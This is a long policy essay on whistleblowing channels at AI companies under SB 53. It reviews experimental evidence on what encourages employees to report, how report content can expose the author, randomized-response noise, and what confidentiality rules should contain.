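People are bad at predicting how they will behave under pressure. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request of 149 participants. Of these, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the experimenter to a higher authority. In a separate group of 138 people asked only to predict their own behaviour, 4 percent thought they would comply. A safety researcher who ticks "very likely to report" on a questionnaire may therefore say nothing when a senior executive is involved.

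Overstated courage matters less when comparing two groups, because the difference between them is still correct if everyone overstates by the same amount. A more serious problem is that a feature of the reporting channel may matter more or less in a real decision than in a hypothetical one.

The evidence on that problem is mixed. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total, and found that intentions to report and actual reporting correlated with different factors. But the samples came from studies with different designs. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, asked about both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company and were asked what they had done about it, while the rest were asked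 what they would do in a similar case.

Fear of retaliation and the company's compliance measures mattered in both groups, but more for real decisions than for hypothetical ones. In the main analysis, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in actual reporting, compared with 0.08 points in intended reporting. Compliance measures, such as a code of conduct and training, had a coefficient of 0.59 for real decisions and 0.30 for hypothetical ones. Oelrich concludes that intention studies identify the right factors but understate their effects.

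The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. Oelrich scored real decisions as either 5 for yes or 1 for no, while hypothetical answers could fall anywhere between. This difference in scoring can by itself make the real effects look larger. When Oelrich scored both kinds of answer as yes or no, the coefficient for compliance measures was 0.72 for real decisions and 0.77 or 0.90 for hypothetical ones, depending on which answers counted. For fear, the difference was no longer significant in the stricter comparison. People who stayed silent may also remember more fear than they felt, because it gives them an excuse.

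Other research suggests the opposite error, that people overestimate how much organisational factors affect reporting. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study in which Dungan, Young and Waytz polled 150 people from many professions. Respondents expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others. If that is right, a new channel owner might change real behaviour less than a scenario suggests. Scenario experiments therefore provide decent evidence of an effect's direction but poor evidence of its size.

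### Internal and external operators

*An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009) describes two experiments in which participants were more willing to report fraud through an internal hotline than through an outside one. The first experiment compared an outside hotline that had strong safeguards with an internal one that had weaker safeguards. Because those hotlines differed in several ways, the second experiment changed only the operator. The researchers had expected employees to trust an outside hotline more, as one might, because the people who answer it don't work for anyone the report might accuse.

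A later experiment found the reverse among lower-level employees, who were more willing to report when a third party ran the channel. The outside operator also reduced the *bystander effect*, people's tendency to hold back when others know about the same problem. That would help in the case of the missing test, where perhaps five people knew the results were due and each could wait for someone else to speak.

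The reason the two results conflict is unclear. Junior employees may have more to fear from insiders. An outside operator may also seem safe but remote, so someone who doubts that a call centre can explain a missing biological test to anyone with authority might prefer an insider. Both explanations are guesses. The experiments don't currently support a rule requiring every company to use an outside operator, and a company can't cite them to show that its hotline vendor makes its process reasonable.

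The comparison between internal and external hotlines is also only loosely related to conflicts of interest, because participants who are told only who answers the phone have to guess who decides what to do about the report.

Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, varied whether an anonymous channel existed and how good the company's internal audit department was. The department's quality generally did not affect people's willingness to report through non-anonymous channels. This gives some reason to doubt that a better-designed recipient will by itself produce more reports, though a good department is not necessarily an independent one.

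When the anonymous channel was available, participants were less likely to use the other routes. Some of the reports that SB 53's channel receives may therefore come from people who would otherwise have spoken to a manager. That could be a loss if the manager would have found the test results within an hour, but a gain if the manager worked for the executive who skipped the test.

Experiments better support the idea that employees hesitate to report people far above them. A recent meta-analysis of studies on reporting intentions found that people were more willing to report someone close to their own rank, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were less willing to report friends, and this effect was somewhat stronger. This evidence suggests that a safety researcher would be more willing to report a colleague on another team than a senior executive, even if the report went to an ideal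 recipient. Taking the channel away from the implicated executive removes one obstacle, but the executive's rank would still discourage some people.

### Promises of protection

Many companies try to reassure employees by listing the reprisals they forbid. The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes an experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault in which such a list had the opposite effect. The participants were 68 graduate auditing students who averaged about a year of auditing experience. They read about an auditor who discovers that the partner supervising a project has clearly violated professional rules, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely the auditor was to use the firm's hotline.

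Half the participants read only that the hotline was for reporting improper conduct and that all responses were anonymous. The other half also read that nobody who reported would suffer intimidation or retaliation, including threats, harassment, loss of a job or promotion, and any other professional, personal or financial reprisal "both now and in the future". The average rating was 5.97 without this passage and 5.09 with it. Participants who read the passage also thought reporting was about 25 percent riskier for the auditor's chances of promotion. Wainberg and Perreault attribute this to people imagining the punishments when they read a vivid list of them.

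That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence on its own. With about 34 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of around two thirds of a standard deviation, and small experiments that find a difference tend to overstate it. Most participants were probably early in their careers. Wainberg and Perreault also varied how secure the auditor's job was and found no significant effect, but conceded that new auditors may have had trouble relating to job security.

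Besides listing reprisals, the added passage also told anyone who suffered retaliation to report it to their direct supervisor or to human resources. The story was about misconduct by the partner in charge of the project, so the direct supervisor might well have been that partner or someone who worked for the partner. Some participants may have reacted to this instruction rather than to the list. A further experiment could separate the two by keeping the list and sending complaints of retaliation to an independent director.

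The result is still a reason to reconsider where a company puts its list of forbidden reprisals. Wainberg and Perreault recommend dropping the vivid list, but not the ban on retaliation. The experiment measured only the reaction of someone deciding whether to report, and other people use the list too. A manager needs to know that moving someone off a project can count as retaliation, and an employee who has already suffered a reprisal needs to recognise it. A company could put one plain sentence banning retaliation beside the reporting form, and keep the full list in its policy and its training for managers.

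Hellegaard (2016), in *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear*, relays Wainberg and Perreault's suggestion that companies describe their commitment to good governance instead of listing protections. The experiment didn't test that wording, and it seems unlikely to impress an employee who has just watched an executive skip a promised test. Their other suggestion, publicising cases in which an employee reported and things went well, is better because it gives readers a different outcome to imagine and addresses the doubt that anyone will act.

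### Protection in practice

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants made actual decisions with real stakes, rather than imagining what they would do. Protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. Wainberg and Perreault's result concerns a way of describing protection, so it should not be read as evidence that protection itself deters people.

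Mechtenberg and colleagues also found that some reports had no merit, and that these gave the participants who acted as prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on wrongdoers. A channel owner at an AI company could react the same way to an inbox full of weak complaints, which is a reason to provide enough staff and technical help to sort reports quickly. It is a poor reason to protect fewer people, because checking whether the results of a promised test exist takes far less effort than checking a typical allegation of fraud.

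*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), another laboratory experiment, found that when the punishment for misconduct was mild, almost nobody reported it, and misconduct was more common with a reporting system than without one. Wrongdoers may have learned from the lack of reports that they were safe. The game was much simpler than a company, but it suggests that regulators shouldn't assume a channel is beneficial just because it exists. If an executive who skips a promised test can expect at most a mild reprimand, putting someone else in charge of the channel may not bring in many more reports.

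### Whether recipients believe anonymous reports

An employee's report achieves little if the recipient doesn't believe it. In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) tested this on 47 chief audit executives and 47 of their deputies. Chief audit executives head the department that checks a company's internal controls, and they often receive or investigate whistleblower reports. The participants averaged 13 years of experience in internal auditing, which makes them a much more realistic sample than a class of students.

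Each participant read a report of fraudulent accounting, either anonymous or from a named source. In some reports, the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in controls that internal audit had already evaluated, which suggested that the participant's own department had failed. In others, the wrongdoer had bypassed the controls. Participants rated the report's credibility and decided how many resources to commit to investigating it.

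Participants found anonymous reports less credible than named ones, and reports that reflected badly on their own department less credible than others. Neither factor significantly changed how much they would spend on investigating. Their comments suggested that they had noticed their doubts and deliberately set them aside to investigate fully.

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) appears to be the published version of the same work, with 79 participants. It confirms both findings about credibility but differs on spending, finding that the executives put *more* resources into the reports that pointed to weak controls. Because the two accounts disagree, it is unclear whether a report that embarrasses the recipient gets extra attention, though neither found that it gets less.

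This result is more favorable to internal recipients than critics of SB 53 might expect, but the executives in the experiment had only a mild conflict of interest. At worst, they had overlooked a weakness, and they had not approved the misconduct. Those who read the more embarrassing version felt more responsible but did not report feeling a significantly greater threat to their reputations. The executives were also spending imaginary money and knew that someone would study their answers. An executive who had ordered a team to skip a safety test would have much more to lose from a real investigation.

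The lower credibility of anonymous reports may help explain why NAVEX's customers substantiate them less often than named ones, since the executives in Guthrie's experiment doubted the anonymous report before any follow-up could begin. A company can limit the damage by basing the decision to investigate on whether a claim can be checked, not on how believable the recipient finds it. The channel owner would then look for the missing test results before forming any opinion of the author.

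### The retracted study of audit committees

The best-known experiment on how boards receive reports is not usable. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, reported that 83 experienced audit committee members gave anonymous allegations less credence and fewer resources, especially when an allegation threatened the members' own reputations. This would have been a strong argument against relying on a board committee to own the reporting channel.

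The journal retracted the article in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), a Bentley University investigation had found compelling evidence that James Hunton fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton also generated the data for this article, and when asked, he did not provide evidence that the data were valid. His co-author, Jacob Rose, requested the retraction in July 2014, soon after receiving the university's report.

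The retraction removes that experiment's evidence on how directors treat anonymous reports, but it doesn't show that they treat them well. The experiment's conclusions can still survive in later work that cited them. *Self regulation of the academic accounting literature* calls this a chain effect, and counts more than 30 retracted papers by Hunton and various co-authors. For example, Guthrie suggests that audit executives may be more diligent than audit committees by comparing her own results with Hunton and Rose's. Her findings about audit executives stand without that comparison, but they don't support a ranking of the two recipients on their own.

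### The untested case of the legal department

Company lawyers oversee reporting channels often enough that their effect on disclosure is worth testing. In a survey for the Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, 27 percent of organisations said their legal department oversaw the hotline. The figures were 42 percent for internal audit, 36 percent each for compliance and the audit committee, and 14 percent for the chief executive, who is the person most likely to be accused in a report on a major decision. Organisations could name more than one overseer, so these figures don't show who has the final say.

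No known experiment names the legal department as the recipient or uses employees of AI companies. The claim that lawyers deter reports therefore has no direct experimental support. One can infer it from a general fear of retaliation, but the conflicting results on outside operators show that sensible inferences about recipients can easily be wrong. The case against having an implicated executive receive reports is stronger. People are less willing to report someone far above them, and experienced auditors gave less credence to reports that reflected on their own work. It would also be very surprising if employees liked sending a complaint to the person it accuses.

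The samples are another reason for caution in applying these findings to AI companies. Auditors have written professional standards and a recognised duty to object when a colleague breaks them, so a scenario about a partner's clear violation has a right answer. A safety researcher is often unsure whether a decision was wrong. That uncertainty might make the researcher more sensitive to who will judge the report, or it might equally make the choice of recipient unimportant, because the researcher would stay silent until the evidence improved.

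A useful experiment would give participants the story of the missing test and vary only the recipient: the legal department, a compliance department that reports to the board, or a committee of directors. Half of each group could also read that the company's lawyers see the reports and represent only the company. This would show whether lawyers deter people in any case, or only once people understand that the lawyers represent the company. The experiment would need about 140 people per recipient, or roughly 420 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between any two recipients. It would need more to measure the effect of the added sentence for each recipient separately. That may be too many people to recruit from AI safety teams alone, but software engineers would be closer to the target population than auditing students.

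Testing real recipients is harder than running scenario experiments, but it can reveal obstacles that those experiments cannot. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* summarises a field study by Soltes of almost 250 firms, in which one in five attempts to report alleged misconduct met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. In one case, the person who answered did not know that the number was the company's hotline.

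Such tests can also burden companies that never agreed to take part. Jaeger, writing for Compliance Week, describes a doctoral student in Singapore who sent fabricated anonymous allegations to numerous companies to see how many would respond. The companies had to pay for the follow-up. At an AI company, a false report about a biological test could delay a release, and staff who learned it was fabricated might doubt the next anonymous report even more.

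A board can avoid most of these problems by testing its own channel. One director could arrange a harmless test report accusing a named executive, tell the company's outside counsel in advance, and stop the exercise before anyone questions staff. The director would learn within days who opened the report, how long it went unopened, and whether the accused executive saw it.

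## How a report can reveal its author, and what confidentiality rules can do

An anonymous form hides the author's name but not what they knew or when they learned it, and at an AI company those two facts may point to a handful of people. A director who sends a test report through the company's channel learns who opened it, but not whether those people could have guessed the author of a real report.

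### Working out the author

Suppose a large developer has 200 covered employees, and one of them reports anonymously that a safety evaluation was badly flawed. With no other information, an executive would give each employee a 0.5 percent chance of being the author. But the report describes results that only 12 people had seen, and three of the 12 had objected to the evaluation in a meeting. Suppose also that each objector is five times as likely as each of the other nine to file a report. If each objector gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1, the weights add up to 24. Each objector then has a 5/24 chance of being the author, about 21 percent, and each of the others has a 1/24 chance, about 4 percent.

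The factor of five is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If objectors are only twice as likely to report, each still has a 13 percent chance of being the author. If they are no more likely than anyone else, each of the 12 has about an 8 percent chance, nearly 17 times the starting figure. The report's content exposes the author most, because it cuts the suspects from 200 to 12. LawAI is right that a channel open only to covered employees makes the author easier to find. In this example, though, opening it to the whole company would help only if people outside the covered group had also seen the results.

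Company records can further narrow the list of possible authors. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of employee monitoring, reports that employers monitor email, phone calls, system logs, and personal phones and computers that connect to company systems, and use software to analyse users' behaviour. Suppose the report quotes a figure from the final draft of the evaluation, and the file's access log shows that only four of the 12 had opened that draft, two of them objectors. The weights are now 5, 5, 1 and 1, so even without the web form's metadata, each of the two objectors has a 42 percent chance of being the author.

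An executive who wants revenge doesn't need proof of who wrote the report. One who quietly drops all three objectors from the next project has a 63 percent chance of punishing the author, and is certain to punish at least two people who reported nothing. The rest of the team learns not to object in meetings. Confidentiality rules therefore protect colleagues as well as authors. They may also protect families, which matters because LawAI points out that SB 53's protections don't extend to relatives, and spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

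The author could leave out the revealing details, but OpenAI warns employees that it may be unable to investigate a report of misconduct that is too vague. The figure from the final draft may be the detail an investigator needs and also the one that identifies the author.

### Why the company's response matters

Even if nobody outside the channel reads the report, the company's reaction can reveal who wrote it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between an employee, a manager and their company. The employee sees whether the manager misbehaves and can complain to the company, which decides whether to intervene. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate against the employee if the company intervenes.

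Suppose the company intervenes only when it receives a complaint. The manager can then infer from any intervention that the employee complained, so the manager can warn the employee in advance that they will lose their job if the company investigates. If the threat works, the employee stays silent. The manager never has to carry the threat out, and so loses very little by making it. The company receives no complaints, so it does not intervene and may conclude that the manager behaves well.

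A company that intervenes after every complaint, and only then, therefore makes it easier for the manager to target retaliation at employees who complain. The company can make this harder by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. An intervention is then weaker evidence that the employee complained. Staying silent also protects the employee less, because the company may intervene anyway and the manager may then punish an employee who said nothing.

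The model assumes a manager who makes deliberate threats, which most executives at AI companies probably would never make. But an employee who only imagines reprisal faces the same choice, so the company has the same reason to hide what prompted its questions.

### Recording some silences as complaints

The simplest way to apply the theory is in a survey with yes-or-no questions. A computer records every yes as a yes, but also turns a fixed share of the noes into yeses at random, and everyone knows that it does this. Let *q* be the share of people who really complain, and *p* the chance that the computer records a silence as a complaint. The probability that a recorded complaint is real is then

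q / (q + (1 − q)p)

The numerator is the number of real complaints, and the denominator is the number of recorded ones. With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, 10 of every 100 employees complain. The computer changes a fifth of the other 90 answers from no to yes, which adds 18 false complaints. Of the 28 recorded complaints, 10 are real, or about 36 percent. If a manager got hold of the data and punished everyone with a recorded yes, nearly two-thirds of those punished would not have complained.

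The company can still estimate how many people complained, but it can't tell who they were. To get the estimate, it subtracts the noise rate from the recorded share and divides by the share of answers it left alone, which gives (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1. The noise protects employees less as complaints become more common. If 30 percent of employees complain, a recorded complaint is real 68 percent of the time.

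In an older technique, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents add the noise themselves. For instance, they roll a die in private, answer yes on a 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. A frightened person who rolls a 1 can still say no, and if enough people do that, a yes becomes incriminating again. Having the computer add the noise avoids this, but employees must then trust whoever runs the computer.

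### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested computer-generated noise in a survey of garment workers in Bangladesh. A manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers wanted to learn how its managers treated them, and it let the researchers survey two of its plants. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers excluded one survey of a worker under 18 and all the surveys by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure, which left 2,143.

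The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questions or questions with noise. In the noisy version, the system set 2 of every 10 answers to yes in advance, whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this and promised workers that anyone who answered yes would not be the only one. The researchers also separately varied whether the interviewer first chatted with the worker to build trust and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

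| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with noise, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |

These increases already exclude the false yeses. The two largest percentages look more precise than they are, because their baselines are only about six or seven people in a comparison group of roughly 400. The increases in percentage points are more reliable. For physical and sexual harassment, the margin of error puts the increase between about 2 and 7 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance.

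The manufacturer already had internal channels, but workers had apparently not told it about most of the sexual harassment they experienced. Judging by what workers told the interviewers, those channels would have alerted it to harassment of about 1.9 percent of its workers, while the noisy survey estimated that 7.7 percent had been harassed.

Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did the friendly chat, though there were signs that these measures worked better in combination with noise. Removing the name field from a company's web form may likewise do little by itself, since people who think someone could trace their answers may not find a shorter form reassuring.

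Workers may have responded to the interviewer's assurance that the system was safe rather than to the noise itself. Boudreau and colleagues tested this by asking everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just heard the assurance were no more likely to answer yes, which suggests that the noise mattered. The researchers also asked two questions to check that workers understood the system. When the researchers counted every answer from workers who got either question wrong as a no, the increases shrank only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They concede that this doesn't settle the question, and propose a trial that uses the same script but has the computer guarantee only one yes in 100.

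### Why noise doesn't suit a technical report

A computer can change an employee's answer from no to yes, but it can't write a convincing account of a missing test for biological weapons on behalf of an employee who reported nothing. If a company invented such reports, its staff would waste days investigating imaginary failures, and the real report would still stand out because its details were correct.

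Noisy evidence also justifies only a mild response. Boudreau and colleagues suggest sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their work more thoroughly that year, but not dismissal. A missing safety test a week before a release requires a stronger response, such as a delay, which the company can justify only if it knows the warning is real.

An AI company could still use a noisy survey to learn whether there is a problem to investigate. Suppose it asks all 200 covered employees every quarter whether they know of a promised safety test that did not take place, but records a random 40 of the answers as yes whatever those employees say. If nobody knows of one, the total is exactly 40. If five people do, on average one of them will be among the 40, and the total will be about 44. With a total of 44, the board can be sure that at least four people answered yes, but any single recorded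 yes has only about an 11 percent chance of being real.

Fixing the number in advance makes this possible. If the computer instead decided separately for each employee, the total would typically vary by five or six, so four extra yeses could easily be due to chance. But Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number gives employees less protection if the data leak.

The theory is also useful when somebody has sent a detailed report, because a company can make its *checks* routine. Suppose employees complain about a tenth of releases, and the company also inspects the test records of a fifth of the others, chosen at random. By the same formula, an executive who hears of an inspection can put the chance that a complaint prompted it at only 36 percent. If the company inspects the records of every release, the executive can't infer anything from an inspection about whether someone complained.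 Confirming that each promised test has results takes little work compared with running the tests, so a large developer could do it every time. The researcher's report would then affect only how carefully someone examined the records.

### What a confidentiality policy should contain

Routine checks won't cover everything employees report, and someone still has to read the reports. SB 53 doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. Luskin and LawAI both want confidentiality rules for internal reports, but neither says what the rules should contain. One way to write them is to follow the researcher's report through the company and ask where it could reveal the researcher's identity.

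The policy should list, by job title, the two or three people who may open a report, and name a substitute for anyone the report implicates. Limiting access to people who "need to know" is a poor alternative because the report's author can't tell in advance who will qualify. At OpenAI, an investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal typically leads a misconduct case, often working with human resources, and discusses the findings with "need-to-know partners". Each of these people may have a good reason to be involved, but a security team is an awkward choice if it also runs the monitoring tools that could identify the author.

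Nobody else should learn the author's identity without the author's consent. As in the European directive, this rule should also cover information from which someone could work out who the author is. Consent should be specific. For example, the author might agree to let a particular biologist know who they are, rather than agree to "sharing as appropriate". The company should promise to look into the report whether or not the author consents, because otherwise the author has little real choice.

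Confidentiality rules should also ban attempts to identify the author. The ban needs to cover asking colleagues, matching the report against access logs, comparing its writing style with employees' messages, and passing on a guess. The rules can require an executive who works out who the author is by accident to tell the channel owner, who can then watch for retaliation.

The ban should extend to paperwork that makes employees identify themselves as whistleblowers. According to the National Law Review, the SEC objected to separation agreements at the investment firm Two Sigma that in effect required departing employees to disclose complaints they had already made. The agreements also said employees were free to report violations, but the SEC found this inadequate because it protected only future reports.

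Someone on the short list of readers should then remove identifying detail before an expert or an executive sees anything. Suppose the researcher wrote: "I went to check the biology results on Tuesday night and the folder was empty, although I had asked about it on Monday." The expert doesn't need to know when the researcher asked or looked. It would be better to ask the testing team for the results of every test that the company's framework promises for this release. That would turn up the missing results without revealing which test prompted the question, or that anyone had complained. The quarterly reports to officers and directors need the same treatment, particularly when they cover only one or two disclosures.

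The company should log each time someone opens the report and each search of employees' records that could reveal its author. A director with no part in the disputed decision should review the log. The log would also help an author who is dismissed and sues, because an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. If the report was anonymous, the company will probably answer that the executive did not know who wrote it. That answer would be hard to believe if the log showed that the executive had asked for the list of people who had opened the folder.

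Exceptions to confidentiality should be few, and employees should be able to read them before they report. They should include a court order, a legal duty to give the name to an authority, and probably an immediate threat to someone's life. The company should warn the author before revealing the name, unless the law forbids it. Having to report a critical safety incident to the state within 24 hours is not by itself a reason to name the author, since the state needs to know what the model did.

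Finally, the policy needs sanctions that apply even to the most senior executives. The board should decide the sanctions when an officer breaks the rules, and they should cover attempts to identify a report's author even when those attempts fail. The chief executive of Barclays tried to identify an author and failed, but that failure would do little to reassure a bank's employees.

### Confidentiality is not silence

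All of these rules bind the people who receive a report. Companies also impose "confidentiality" rules on employees, which can harm them. The clearest example is the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), an order against the contractor whose investigation files the D.C. Circuit had protected a year earlier.

When KBR investigated employees' complaints, its investigators had witnesses, often including the person who had complained, sign a statement at the start of the interview. The statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject without prior authorisation from KBR's legal department, and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. Its stated purpose was to protect the integrity of the review.

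The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC found that the wording of a confidentiality statement KBR had employees sign was enough to violate the rule, although it knew of no employee whom the statement had kept from coming forward and no attempt by KBR to enforce it. Without admitting or denying the findings, KBR agreed to pay $130,000 and to try to contact the US employees who had signed since August 2011. The agency's announcement, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), called the case the first of its kind.

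KBR also added a paragraph that AI companies could adapt. It tells witnesses that nothing in the statement prevents them from reporting possible violations to any government agency, that they don't need the legal department's permission, and that they don't have to tell the company if they do. The last point matters most for confidentiality, because an employee who has to tell the company about a report can't stay anonymous.

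The SEC still enforces the rule, though not often. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes a May 2026 settlement over agreements that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. It was the first such settlement since January 2025. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement, which would be a negligible amount for a large AI developer.

Rule 21F-17 concerns securities law, so it would not cover a warning about a biological test unless the company had also misled its investors. SB 53 fills part of this gap because, as Luskin explains, it prohibits agreements that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures the law protects. A statement like KBR's would probably violate SB 53 if it stopped the researcher from calling the Attorney General.

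A company may still have a good reason to ask witnesses for some discretion. If the researcher's colleagues discuss their interviews with each other, they may work out who complained, and the executive may hear of it. The company could ask them not to speculate about the author or discuss the interview at work until the inquiry ends, and state in the same sentence that they may talk to any authority or to their own lawyer. The author should be free to tell anyone that they wrote the report, because the identity being kept secret is their own.

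### Objections to strict confidentiality

An accused executive whose job is at risk should see the allegation and the evidence, and have a chance to answer before anyone reaches a finding. But they rarely need to know who made the report. If a researcher reports that test results don't exist, for example, the researcher's motives have no bearing on whether they do.

Confidentiality is harder to keep when a colleague says that the executive ordered the team to skip the test. The colleague is a witness, and the executive may need to know who is making the claim to rebut it. If the company can't name the witness, it may be unable to discipline the executive. It can still run the test before the release, because running it doesn't require proof that anyone did wrong.

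Confidentiality also makes investigations slower and sometimes worse. A summary may omit an odd detail that an expert would have recognised, and a recipient who already finds anonymous reports less credible will not find a summary more convincing. The people who hold the original can fill some of the gaps by passing the expert's questions to the author. OpenAI's hotline lets investigators ask an anonymous author for more information or a meeting, though the author may refuse to meet. This works only if the author keeps checking for messages. When a release is days away, it may be better for the company to check the claim immediately with the information it has.

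Some reports will be malicious. An engineer might falsely report that test results are missing to delay a rival's project, and a ban on finding the author would protect that engineer too. OpenAI's policy sensibly denies protection to people who raise concerns they know are false. But a company may be able to disprove a false claim about missing results within an afternoon, whoever made it. If a company copies Barclays' exception for reports found to be both false and malicious, a director with no stake in the matter should apply it. A company could also leave out the exception, because it gives an executive a reason to press for a finding of malice.

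How a company responds to reports also affects the temptation to misuse them. Boudreau and colleagues point out that a worker who wants a manager's job gains little if a complaint only sends the manager to a seminar, but gains more if recorded complaints count against the manager's promotion. Similarly, a saboteur at an AI company has little to gain if the company answers a report by checking records, and much more if it suspends a project whenever a report arrives.

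AI companies have a stronger objection than most employers to limits on monitoring, because a stolen model could cause enormous harm and they need to know who opens sensitive files. They should keep their access logs but restrict how the logs are used. Security staff could keep investigating unusual downloads without seeing any reports, and would need written permission only for searches that might identify a report's author. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* examines cases in which employers' monitoring went beyond its stated purpose, so a written limit is not enough, and someone outside the security team has to check the searches. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to identify someone who reported internally, because the information has not left the company.

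The most troubling objection is that a good policy may give employees a false sense of safety. Even if it forbids executives to act on a guess about who wrote a report, they can still guess, and the three people who objected in the meeting will still be the most likely authors. An employee who trusts the word "anonymous" may include details that they would have left out if they had expected to be identified. This mistake would do the most harm to an employee without reasonable cause, because SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation.

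The company can reduce this risk by using the space before the form's text box to list the job titles of the people who will read the report, warn that details may identify the author, and ask roughly how many people know the same facts. A researcher who answers "five" may leave out the conversation on Monday, talk to a lawyer first, or go straight to the Attorney General.
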